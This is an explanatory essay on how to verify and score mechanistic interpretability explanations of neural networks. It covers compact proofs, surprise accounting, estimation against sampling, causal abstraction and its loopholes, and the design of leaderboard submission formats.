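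Bounding the error for frac_prevs takes only a few steps. Suppose the explanation claims that the first-layer MLP marks "x" as 1 and every other letter as 0, and that the trained MLP actually writes 1 for "x", 0.05 for "a", −0.03 for "b" and 0 for "d". Suppose also that the second-layer head averages these marks exactly. The submitter provides a short program and an argument. The program runs the MLP on each letter and returns the largest difference from the claimed mark, here 0.05. The argument is that if no mark is off by more than 0.05, their average can't be either. The network's output is therefore within 0.05 of the true share of "x" on every row, so four checks cover all 256 rows of four letters and all 1,048,576 rows of ten.

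A wrong explanation can't produce a false bound here, because the argument holds for any MLP. If the submitter claimed that the MLP marks every letter except "x", the program would compute a difference of about 1, which is too large to be useful for a share between 0 and 1.

### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves performance bounds for transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. The 151 networks, trained from different random seeds, had an average accuracy of 99.92 percent.

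A submission in this format has two parts. $C$ is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. $Q$ is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

$$C(\mathcal{M}) \le \text{accuracy}(\mathcal{M}) \quad \text{for every network } \mathcal{M} \text{ of this architecture}$$

The checker runs $C$ on the trained network to get a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Because $Q$ is short, Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to run $C$.

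Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs finds its exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ FLOPs. An explanation is useful if it gives a high guarantee with much less compute. A program that always returns 0 takes almost no compute, but its guarantee is trivial.

In these networks, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next lower integer. On the input 10, 12, 11, 10, the head would give about 69 percent of its weight to the 12 and 20 percent to the 11, so 12 gets the largest boost in the output.

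Because the head takes a weighted average, $C$ can skip most inputs. It checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover 3, 7, 5, 2, it checks inputs made from 7, 2 and 3 and inputs made from 7, 2 and 5. If the network gets all of these right, $Q$ implies that it also gets 3, 7, 5, 2 right. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. A still shorter proof uses the finding that attention hardly depends on the last number, which lets $C$ take one worst case over all sufficiently small numbers instead of checking each one.

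| Proof | FLOPs | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the operations by a further factor of 16 loses another 25 points.

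The averaging trick in the last row is algebraic. Suppose $C$ must bound the minimum of $f(y) + g(y,z)$ from below, but checking every combination of $y$ and $z$ would take too much computation. Let $f$ be 0 when $y = 0$ and 10 when $y = 1$, and let $g$ be about 10 when $y = 0$ and about 0 when $y = 1$, varying by at most 0.1 with $z$. The sum is never below 9.9. Adding the separate minima of $f$ and $g$ gives only −0.1, because each minimum uses a different $y$. Moving the average of $g$ for each $y$ into $f$ first raises the bound to 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. A submitter has to know that $g$ barely depends on $z$ to see that this will help.

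Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the sub-cubic proof. To measure how much understanding each one uses, they counted the numbers a reader would still need to describe the network fully if the explanation's assumptions held. A lower count means more understanding. Running every input leaves about $2^{30}$ numbers, one for each possible answer on each input, while the cubic proof leaves $2^{14}$ and the sub-cubic proof $2^{13}$. Shorter proofs tended to use more understanding. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee also tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation better, although even the clearest trend explained only 41 percent of the variation.

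Ayonrinde and Jaburi present compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation, however the researcher found it. But the grade also depends on the submitter's skill at writing proofs. The two sub-cubic proofs in the table leave about the same number of values unexplained, yet one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other.

### Why small errors make bounds loose

A proof has to assume worst-case values for the parts of the network it leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

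Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.5, and an explanation leaves 100 errors of up to 0.01 in either direction. In the worst case they add up to 1, so a proof can't guarantee that the correct answer stays ahead. If the errors are independent and as often positive as negative, their sum will typically be 0.1 or less, and the correct answer will almost certainly stay ahead.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores. The matrix that determines them is a product of several others, and one simple pattern in it is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole product with that pattern causes little error. But when they simplified each factor separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying the matrices out would have avoided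 this, but it takes a lot of computation, which short proofs are meant to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would make this a lasting obstacle.

Their networks also had only one layer and lacked the MLPs and layer normalisation of a language model. Even for these networks, they couldn't substantially shorten the part of the proof about copying, and the proofs led to no new kind of insight into the networks.

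### Estimates that can change

The Alignment Research Center, which supported the work on compact proofs, argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees won't scale to large networks because a proof has to establish the absence of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0s, but a tenth is the obvious estimate as long as nobody knows of a pattern.

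A heuristic explanation treats parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and it gives a best guess instead of a bound. In the example with 100 errors, the guess would be that they mostly cancel. If someone showed that all the errors are positive whenever the input contains a certain word, the estimate would have to change. For the networks that find the largest number, a draft by Gabriel Wu follows roughly the same analysis as the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. The Alignment Research Center reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

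### Counting the surprise

An estimate could be right by luck, or because the explanation has so many adjustable details that it would fit anything. Surprise accounting charges for both in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The explanation's score is the sum of two numbers, and lower is better. The first is the number of yes/no facts about the network that the explanation relies on, counted as one bit each. The second is the remaining surprise, which is the number of bits needed to account for the behaviour once we know those facts.

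The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with an eight-input circuit of logic gates. Its top and bottom halves read the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs, and an explanation should make this less surprising.

| What the explanation points out | Cost | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
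| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so each output takes one bit to encode. An OR gate with random inputs returns TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing this reduces each TRUE to $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits, or 106.25 bits for all 256. The NOT gates in the two halves match up in 15 pairs, which takes 15 bits to state. This pattern makes the halves disagree slightly more often than chance and raises the estimated probability of TRUE to 0.78125. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Stating this takes 7 bits and completes the explanation, which shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE.

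The pattern of NOT gates is an essential part of the full explanation, but on its own it lowers the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit. A submission that found only this pattern would get almost no credit on a leaderboard ranked by total surprise.

Surprise accounting also suggests when to stop looking for more structure. An explanation is complete if its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of selection used to produce the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and derived the bottom half from it, so there is no further structure to find. Nobody knows the number of bits exactly for a trained network.

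The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* applies the method to a recurrent network with ten parameters, which reads two numbers and reports the position of the smaller one. The paper counts 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in four regions of the input space, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that are almost equal. It considers the total of 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of selection in training. The explanation predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

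They more or less understand a related network with 32 parameters, but not the one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. In the larger network, they identified neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out, and they used the idea to build a better network by hand. But they worked out only 5 of the 16 hidden neurons this way and had no method for handling the approximation errors. A submission of labelled features could get credit for those five neurons, but their standard requires an explanation to lead to a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

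### Competing with a random sample

Surprise is difficult to count, so the Alignment Research Center now relies more on a simpler test, which compares the squared error of an estimate with that of random sampling using the same amount of compute.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* turns this into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For any network there should be an explanation, no longer than roughly the network's own parameters, that lets an estimator run in the time of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network and satisfy

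$$(\text{estimate} - \text{true average})^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \cdot \text{variance of the output}$$

This is the error to expect from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator has to do as well as 10,000 samples.

As it stands, the explanation could just include the true average. The final version therefore requires the average in a randomly chosen context that isn't known when the explanation is written. A table of answers for every context would usually be too long.

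The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which the Alignment Research Center has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose its initial estimate of an average is 0, and it then checks 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets a 1 each time. A sampling method would now estimate 1, while a mechanistic one would estimate $100/2^n$, because the results give no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs.

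Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate the average output of MLPs with random weights instead of estimating it from sampled inputs. If the input to a single neuron follows a standard normal distribution, the average of its ReLU output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. A formula gives this immediately, while sampling needs about 3,400 draws to get a typical error of 0.01. In later layers, the inputs to the neurons are only approximately normal, so the method passes means and covariances from layer to layer, along with higher-order statistics, called cumulants, that measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

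The experiments used networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best methods had about a thousandth of the error of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four layers, the advantage was a factor of 10 to 100. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. There is also a proof that, for a fixed depth, the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough, but it covers only polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small error targets. These comparisons measure computation in FLOPs, but the method spends most of its running time on steps that add few FLOPs.

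This is strong evidence that calculation can replace sampling in wide, shallow random networks. It is only indirect evidence about explanations, because a random network has learned nothing and the estimator works without an explanation.

In 2026 the center and AIcrowd, a competition platform, opened a contest to improve these methods. It began with networks of eight hidden layers, the depth at which the published method struggles. Entrants submit a program that takes a network's weights and estimates the average activation of every neuron. For each network, the checker computes

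$$\text{score} = \text{squared error in the last layer} \times \max\!\left(0.5,\ \frac{\text{computation used}}{\text{budget}}\right)$$

and lower is better. Taking half as many samples doubles the expected error and halves the second factor, so a sampling method can't gain by stopping early. The final ranking uses new networks from a private random seed, so the hidden test consists of networks instead of inputs. AIcrowd scheduled the results for October 1, 2026.

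The rules of the Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge permit sampling, so the checker doesn't have to determine whether a method is mechanistic. It still needs to count operations, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* warns that a program can hack the counter, for example by changing the stored count.

### What a calculation adds to an intervention test

A sample can give more information than a proof about a network's overall accuracy. If a network that picks the largest number answers 1,000 random inputs correctly, we can be 95 percent confident that its accuracy is above 99.7 percent. The cubic proof guarantees only 95.3 percent, which leaves room for about 787,000 wrong answers. But the proof also guarantees that the network is right on each input that $C$ counts as correct, while the sample gives no certainty about any input outside it.

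Estimates are most useful for rare events. Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take and used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a threshold. For events that occur about once in 570,000 inputs, the method's typical error was under 30 percent of the true probability, while 5,695 samples would usually contain no such event. These errors are averages over many random networks, so they don't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network.

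Interventions remain better evidence than proof or calculation about what happens inside a network. A bound on accuracy doesn't predict the effect of swapping internal values, and a network could store a carry it never uses without affecting the bound. Palumbo and colleagues do compare internal states in their axioms, but they estimate the failure rates from a test set.

Calculation also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. A description like "four numbers between 0 and 63, all equally likely" is easy to write, but nobody can write one for the questions people ask a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes learning the input distribution from samples while still analysing the network itself mechanistically, and reports little concrete work on it so far.

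These methods also don't guarantee that a person can read the explanation. The proofs for the largest-number task use steps that a person can follow, but the explanations in the matching sampling principle may be as large as the network and just as hard to read, because only the estimator has to use them. The Alignment Research Center also doesn't require the estimator to be able to verify them.

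The finished weights may not contain enough information to write such an explanation. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that an observer can learn nothing from its code except its outputs. If weights can be scrambled in the same way, analysing them after training would fail in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to build explanations during training by recording structure as it forms, but it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning such structure into a better estimate. If the plan is right, submitters may need information from training as well as the trained network.

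## Can a submission pass the test and explain nothing?

Causal scrubbing lets a submitter replace the network with a lookup table, provided that $f$, the number being explained, stays the same on every input. For frac_prevs on rows of four letters, a table with 256 entries is enough. The submission can be even shorter if $f$ measures the network's error and the network never makes one. In that case $f$ is 0 on every row, and Redwood Research allows the submitter to replace the whole graph with the constant 0. The scrubbed loss is also 0, so the submission recovers 100 percent of the loss.

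Redwood Research doesn't regard this as a fault, because the method is only meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it describes a mechanism. That is reasonable as long as a researcher reads each submission, since anyone can recognise a table or a constant. But no one reads the submissions to a leaderboard, and a table can also be much harder to recognise. In causal abstraction, the correspondence map can be a neural network whose weights encode the table.

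### A map that does the computing

In its most general form, causal abstraction allows the featurizer to be any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom, almost any network matches any algorithm for its task. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
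- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would make the network give each possible answer.
- The network is large enough for every variable to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The compiled frac_prevs network shows how the proof works. Suppose we score only the fourth output, and a submitter claims that the network counts in binary. The submitter's algorithm has a variable $W$ for the number of complete pairs of "x"s and a variable $V$ for the number of "x"s left over, which is 0 or 1. Its output is $(2W + V)/4$. "x a x b" has $W = 1$ and $V = 0$, and "a a x b" has $W = 0$ and $V = 1$. If the checker replaces $V$ in "x a x b" with its value from "a a x b", the algorithm predicts $(2 + 1)/4 = 3/4$.

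The network averages marks and has no binary digits, but a featurizer can still make the prediction hold. The activations after the first layer contain all four letters, so a function of them can identify which of the 256 rows was the input. The featurizer can number the rows and write the input row's number into two coordinates, one for $V$ and one for everything else. If "x a x b" is row 40 and "a a x b" is row 7, their coordinates are (40, 40) and (7, 7), and the swap produces (7, 40).

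No row has these coordinates, so the inverse featurizer can map them to any activations not already assigned to other coordinates. It looks up what the algorithm predicts for this pair of rows and returns activations that make the second layer output 3/4. It can use the activations for "x x x b" with a tiny change in a dimension that the second layer ignores. Each of the 65,280 such mixed pairs gets a different tiny change, which keeps the function invertible, and the submission scores an IIA of 100 percent.

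The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The featurizer can identify the input because different inputs have different activations. Because every answer is reachable, the inverse can always return an activation that produces the required answer. These activations never run out, since the inputs are countable while activations are real numbers. The last assumption is needed for runs without a swap, where the featurizer and its inverse cancel out and the network's own output must be correct.

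Most of these assumptions are realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely produces different activations for different inputs, if we ignore rounding. Their proof covers the activations of a whole layer, but MIB applies a featurizer at selected token positions. They only conjecture that the same holds at a single position.

Checking the intermediate steps, as Palumbo and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem if the translation functions are equally unrestricted. An abstraction function that can identify the row can also look up the state that the submitted program would reach.

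### Matching networks that can't do the task

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: one that selects individual neurons, one that uses a rotation, as DAS does, and one that uses a reversible network (RevNet), a neural network built to be invertible. Adding layers to a RevNet makes the map more powerful.

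The first experiment used a version of the task in which a network compares two pairs of shapes, with lists of four numbers instead of shapes. The network was an MLP with three layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99 percent of the time. With a linear map, the algorithm that checks both pairs for equality matched the network well in the early layers and much worse in the third. A researcher would naturally conclude that the network stores the two results early on and has merged them by the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the match was almost perfect in all three layers, which removed the reason for that conclusion.

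Sutter and colleagues then tried the same task on untrained MLPs with random weights. The most complex maps reached an IIA above 80 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

The results for language models were even more extreme. The task was indirect object identification, the one with Mary and John. The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The models, from the open Pythia family, had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learn the task, but with RevNet maps the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of all four sizes 100 percent of the time.

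A network that can't do the task can still get a perfect score because IIA counts runs with a swap, and after a swap the inverse map sets the activations. A checker that also ran the network without swaps would detect its mistakes. MIB partly guards against this problem by leaving out examples that the network gets wrong. But leaving them out doesn't help if the network solves the task with a different algorithm from the submitted one, which is the case the theorem is about.

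Pythia 410M began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer RevNet matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training, and a four-layer one did so except for a dip around step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. A perfect score alone is therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned, but the complexity of the map needed to get one does seem to reflect it.

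The trained maps could not match every algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also tested one for the equality task that stores the first list of numbers and works out the answer from there. Its IIA stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. The information was available, since no two of the 1.28 million sampled inputs had the same activations. But similar cases had activations that were close together. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two equality results were 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest inputs with different results.

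A RevNet trained to separate these inputs scored over 99 percent on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them. With the full training set of 1.28 million, it never scored above 55 percent, even on the training examples. A test that limits the size of the map can therefore still reject some algorithms that, by the theorem, would pass with a large enough map.

A failure to match isn't conclusive either. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the name task on five versions of Pythia 410M trained from different random seeds, they found no match for one version that had learned the task. They suspect the map was poorly trained. On a random 31M model, the map's loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps before suddenly dropping, so stopping before then would have produced a low score.

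### Non-linear steps on the leaderboard

MIB's causal variable track has also received non-linear entries. Hirlimann and colleagues, the only team to enter the track in 2025, submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through tanh, which squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1. The other also adds a small MLP. The table gives their IIA (in percent) for Llama-3.1 8B from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, with the average over layers first and the best layer second. A dash means there was no entry.

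| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With MLP and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 / 83 | 84 / 89 | 83 / 89 |
| Country of a city | 58 / 64 | 70 / 79 | 70 / 78 |
| Language of a city | 63 / 70 | 72 / 79 | 72 / 79 |
| Option position | 77 / 91 | – | 81 / 94 |
| Output letter | 94 / 100 | – | 95 / 100 |
| Carry in addition | 54 / 65 | 53 / 65 | – |

The organisers cite Sutter and colleagues and warn that such featurizers might find variables that aren't in the model. They ask for more controls before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about Llama.

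I don't think the table shows the theorem at work, though. If the map were doing the computing itself, extra capacity should help, but the more expressive version with the MLP did no better on the questions about cities than the version without it. The tanh version also gained nothing on the carry, which requires calculation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes the MLP as active only during training, so the featurizer that the checker ran may have been much closer to an ordinary rotation than its name suggests.

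It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from hidden data. Scores rose most on the questions about cities, but that task has only one listed test set, of 1,000 examples, while the other tasks have a public and a private one.

### Would a hidden test catch it?

Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on held-out data, and the random language models still scored 100 percent. In the name task, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When they tested on names that weren't in the training data, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random model. For the trained 410M model, the RevNet map still matched perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

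This is good evidence that the map for the random model depended on the names it had seen. A hidden test therefore has to vary whatever the map might depend on, such as the names. MIB's private set for this task contains new names and objects, but nobody submitted an entry for the task in the 2025 variable track.

New names can expose a memorised table, but they can't expose a map that has learned a general rule and applies it itself. The claim that frac_prevs counts in binary needs no table. Take the output of the second-layer head at the fourth position. One of its dimensions holds the running share, and multiplying that by 4 gives the number of "x"s, $s$. Let $u$ be another dimension, which is always 0. The featurizer then computes

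$$W = u + \lfloor s/2 \rfloor, \qquad V = s - 2W$$

where $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ means rounding down. This is invertible, because $s = V + 2W$ and $u = W - \lfloor s/2 \rfloor$. For "x a x b", $s = 2$, so $W = 1$ and $V = 0$. If the checker inserts $V = 1$ from "a a x b", the inverse returns $s = 3$ and $u = 0$, and the network outputs 3/4, as the binary algorithm predicts.

The same two equations work for every row of four letters, and for other lengths if we replace the 4. They make no errors, so a larger hidden test will never find one. But the featurizer, not any part of the network, divides the "x"s into pairs and a remainder, and the featurizer's inverse puts the number back together.

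The binary algorithm makes correct predictions about swaps, and one could defend it as just another description of the running share. But someone who took it as an account of the mechanism would look for the step that computes the remainder and wouldn't find it.

A rotation can't make the network output 3/4. If the checker swaps values along any set of directions in the head's output, the new share always lies between the shares of the two rows, which are 1/4 and 1/2 here.

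### When several explanations pass

The compiled network now has two explanations with perfect scores, one that averages marks and one that counts in binary. This can also happen outside small examples with contrived maps. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. Two careful submitters could therefore submit different explanations and both pass.

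Before a checker can do anything about this, it has to determine whether two submissions really disagree. They might describe the same mechanism in different words, like two explanations of frac_prevs that differ only in reversing the labels on the marks. Sun and Toneva propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate equivalence from the networks' activations, rather than from the written explanations, using the congruity score that separated the sorting programs from the counting programs.

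Sun and Toneva also tested the congruity score on language models that had learned the name task, making ten variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit, while Pythia models of different sizes share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models for unknown reasons.

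The theorem creates a problem for this criterion if maps are unrestricted, because every network that meets the assumptions then implements every algorithm for its task. Those algorithms have the same implementations, so the criterion would count them as equivalent, including averaging and counting in binary. Sun and Toneva avoid this in practice by comparing activations using linear transformations. Whether they count two explanations as the same therefore also depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

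A checker could compare two RASP programs by compiling both into networks, but a circuit file doesn't contain enough information to build one.

### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest remedy is to restrict featurizers to rotations. In the experiments on Pythia 410M, results with linear maps followed the model's accuracy much more closely than results with RevNets did. Linear maps can also distinguish algorithms that always give the same output. Sutter and colleagues trained an MLP to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C each indicate whether two lists of numbers are equal. The network could compute the two "and"s first, or compute "A or C" first and combine that with B. Linear maps gave the second algorithm the higher IIA, particularly in later layers, where the first algorithm's IIA fell to nearly 50 percent.

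However, a linear map may miss variables that a network stores in some other way. For example, a checker that allows only rotations would reject a correct explanation of the recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. Researchers have also found days of the week arranged in a circle in the activations of language models, and numbers arranged in a helix. These cases are less of a problem, because a rotation can still isolate the whole plane that contains the circle.

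Linear maps can also mislead in the other direction. Sutter and colleagues sometimes got an IIA higher than the model's own accuracy with linear maps, which suggests that a linear map can learn part of the task too. They also cite Makelov and colleagues, who showed that swapping a linear subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Others have replied that this depends on how one evaluates the swap and what one means by a cause.

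I think rotations are still the right default for a leaderboard, because a false acceptance is hard to notice once it has a high score, while a rejected submitter can argue for an exception. But a low score should count only as "not found with a linear map".

### Putting a price on complexity

A checker could instead allow any map and penalize its complexity, much as surprise accounting penalizes an explanation for the facts it uses. Pythia's training curves support this idea, since the maps required became simpler as the model learned the task.

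Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the activations. Proposed solutions included measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved, and they see no principled way to trade off complexity against accuracy for correspondence maps either.

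The binary map shows one reason why it's hard. The map takes two short equations, so any reasonable penalty for complexity would be small. It would rank below a submission that uses the running share directly, which needs no equations. But if nobody had submitted that simpler explanation, the binary one would pass. A complexity penalty can help to rank rival explanations, but it offers less protection when there is only one.

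### Running controls

A much easier precaution is to train the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights. If the random copy also scores 100 percent, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned in training. This control would have shown that the perfect matches in the name task were uninformative, at least when the test reused the training names. It should be a routine requirement for any submission with a learned featurizer.

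A large gap between the trained and the random network doesn't show that the submitted algorithm is right. The two-equation binary map would fail on a random copy of frac_prevs, because that copy doesn't compute a running share for the map to split up, so the map would pass the control with the largest possible gap.

A second control keeps the trained network and changes the algorithm. The checker trains the same kind of map for a decoy algorithm, which gives the right outputs but which the network is unlikely to use. In the equality task, the algorithm that stores the first list would have served as a decoy. RevNets matched the equality algorithms almost perfectly and the list-storing one at about 50 percent, so they at least did not match every algorithm. But someone has to choose the decoys, and one that is too easy to reject makes any submission look good.

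When a network's algorithm is known, as with those from Tracr and InterpBench, a researcher can choose decoy programs that the network certainly doesn't run. The researcher can then count how often a method accepts a decoy and how often it misses the program the network does run. This is the only direct measure of false acceptances, but it tests the method that produces submissions, not a particular submission about Llama. A kind of map that works well on a small compiled network may be able to do far more of the computation itself in a model whose activations have thousands of dimensions.

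### Stating the assumptions

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information, and that researchers have to choose one case by case. A submission could state this assumption, along with the type and size of the map, the data used to train it and the results of any controls. Other researchers could then challenge the explanation, for instance by trying a smaller map or testing the same map on names that were not in its training data.

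A program can check only some of the assumptions a submission states. It can search for inputs with identical activations and confirm that a featurizer is a rotation. But a high score from a linear map doesn't establish that networks store their variables linearly, because the search considered only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to read their Pythia results as support for linear representations, but they say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument.

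## How does the choice of format decide which explanations get scored?

A checker that allows only linear correspondence maps rejects some explanations without testing them. The submission format excludes more, because a checker can score a claim only if the format lets the submitter state it. The table compares seven kinds of claim across six formats. "Yes" means a submitter can state the claim and a wrong version of it should lower the score.

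| Kind of claim | Circuit file | Causal scrubbing | Algorithm with a map | Program | Feature labels | Proof or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts matter | yes | yes | mapped parts only | with a map | in a graph | no |
| What value a part carries | no | up to relabelling | yes | with a map | on or off | no |
| How the part computes it | no | partly | yes | with a map | no | partly |
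| Behaviour across lengths | no | no | one model per length | yes | simple patterns | yes |
| Backup parts that take over | no | no | with extra variables | no | no | no |
| Continuous or geometric codes | no | poorly | with the right featurizer | as raw matrices | poorly | yes |
| All inputs | sampled | sampled | sampled | sampled | sampled | proof only |

"With a map" means the checker needs both the program and a map of where to intervene in the network. "Sampled" means the checker tests the claim only on the inputs it draws. An algorithm with a correspondence map is the most expressive format, but MIB's leaderboard supplies the algorithm, so submitters provide only the map.

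### Four claims that are hard to submit

Khan and colleagues studied how Llama-3-8B completes prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Attention heads in layers 15 and 16 carry the three numbers to the last token. Head 15.3 (layer 15, head 3) is the main carrier of C, and heads 15.31 and 16.1 can stand in for it. The table shows the model's accuracy on 99 prompts after the researchers set the output of these heads at the last token to zero.

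| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 15.31 | 98% |
| 15.3 | 75% |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 12% |

If the accuracy losses from removing heads 15.3 and 15.31 added up, removing both would leave an accuracy of about 73 percent. Accuracy actually falls to 41 percent, so head 15.31 contributes much more to accuracy once 15.3 is gone.

A circuit file can include head 15.31, but it can't record that the head matters only when 15.3 fails. Including the head also adds edges for little benefit, because a circuit that contains 15.3 already passes on C. A method that overwrites one edge at a time would rank 15.31 near the bottom. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that MIB can automatically score completeness, meaning whether a circuit contains every relevant part, only on the one model whose true circuit they built in. A high-level model could include a variable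 for whether 15.3 is intact, but a checker that only swaps values between ordinary inputs would never change that variable.

Hu and colleagues describe a related problem in neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. In both birds and networks, an intervention's result depends partly on how the rest of the system responds.

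An explanation might claim that a language model stores the days of the week in order on a circle, each a seventh of a turn after the one before. An interchange intervention can copy the plane containing the circle from a prompt about Tuesday into a prompt about Monday. The model should then answer as if the day were Tuesday, but it would also do so if the seven days were scattered over the plane in any order. Testing the circle itself would require rotating Monday's activation by about 51 degrees in the plane and checking whether the model treats the result as Tuesday. MIB's format cannot express this prediction because its checker only copies coordinates from one run to another. Seven separate feature labels would not record the order of the days.

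Suppose the head in a trained frac_prevs network neglects early letters in rows of more than 50. A program that averages all the marks predicts the true share of "x" at every length, so a test on rows of 100 letters would refute it. The three-edge circuit file could still score close to 1 on those rows, because the checker compares the circuit with the network's own output, even when that output is wrong. The file doesn't predict the length at which the network starts to fail.

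The claim that frac_prevs is never off by more than 0.05 is a guarantee about every row. A sample of rows can refute it but can't confirm it, and an estimate gives only an average, so the claim needs a proof.

### Two scores for the same explanation

AgenticInterpBench, the benchmark by Khan and colleagues, shows how much a score can change when the same agent reports its findings in two formats. It contains 84 small transformers with 163 components, 120 of them MLPs and 43 attention heads. The agent is given the circuit and has to explain each component with a short prose note and one of five tags:

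- INDICATOR: detects a property of one token and outputs yes or no.
- MAPPER: turns the value at one position into another value that isn't just yes or no.
- COMBINER: merges two or more earlier signals.
- AGGREGATOR: summarises several positions, for example as a count or a fraction.
- ROUTER: copies content from one position to another.

In frac_prevs, the first-layer MLP is an INDICATOR and head 2 of the second layer is an AGGREGATOR. The agent also has to describe the whole circuit's task.

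A program grades the tags against an answer key. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each note with a reference note and rate it wrong, partly correct or correct. Each note gets the lower of its two ratings, and the scores are averaged on a scale from 0 to 1. To check the language models' ratings, two people rated 68 notes without knowing which model had written them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two people agreed with each other at 0.83, and the language models agreed with them at 0.76.

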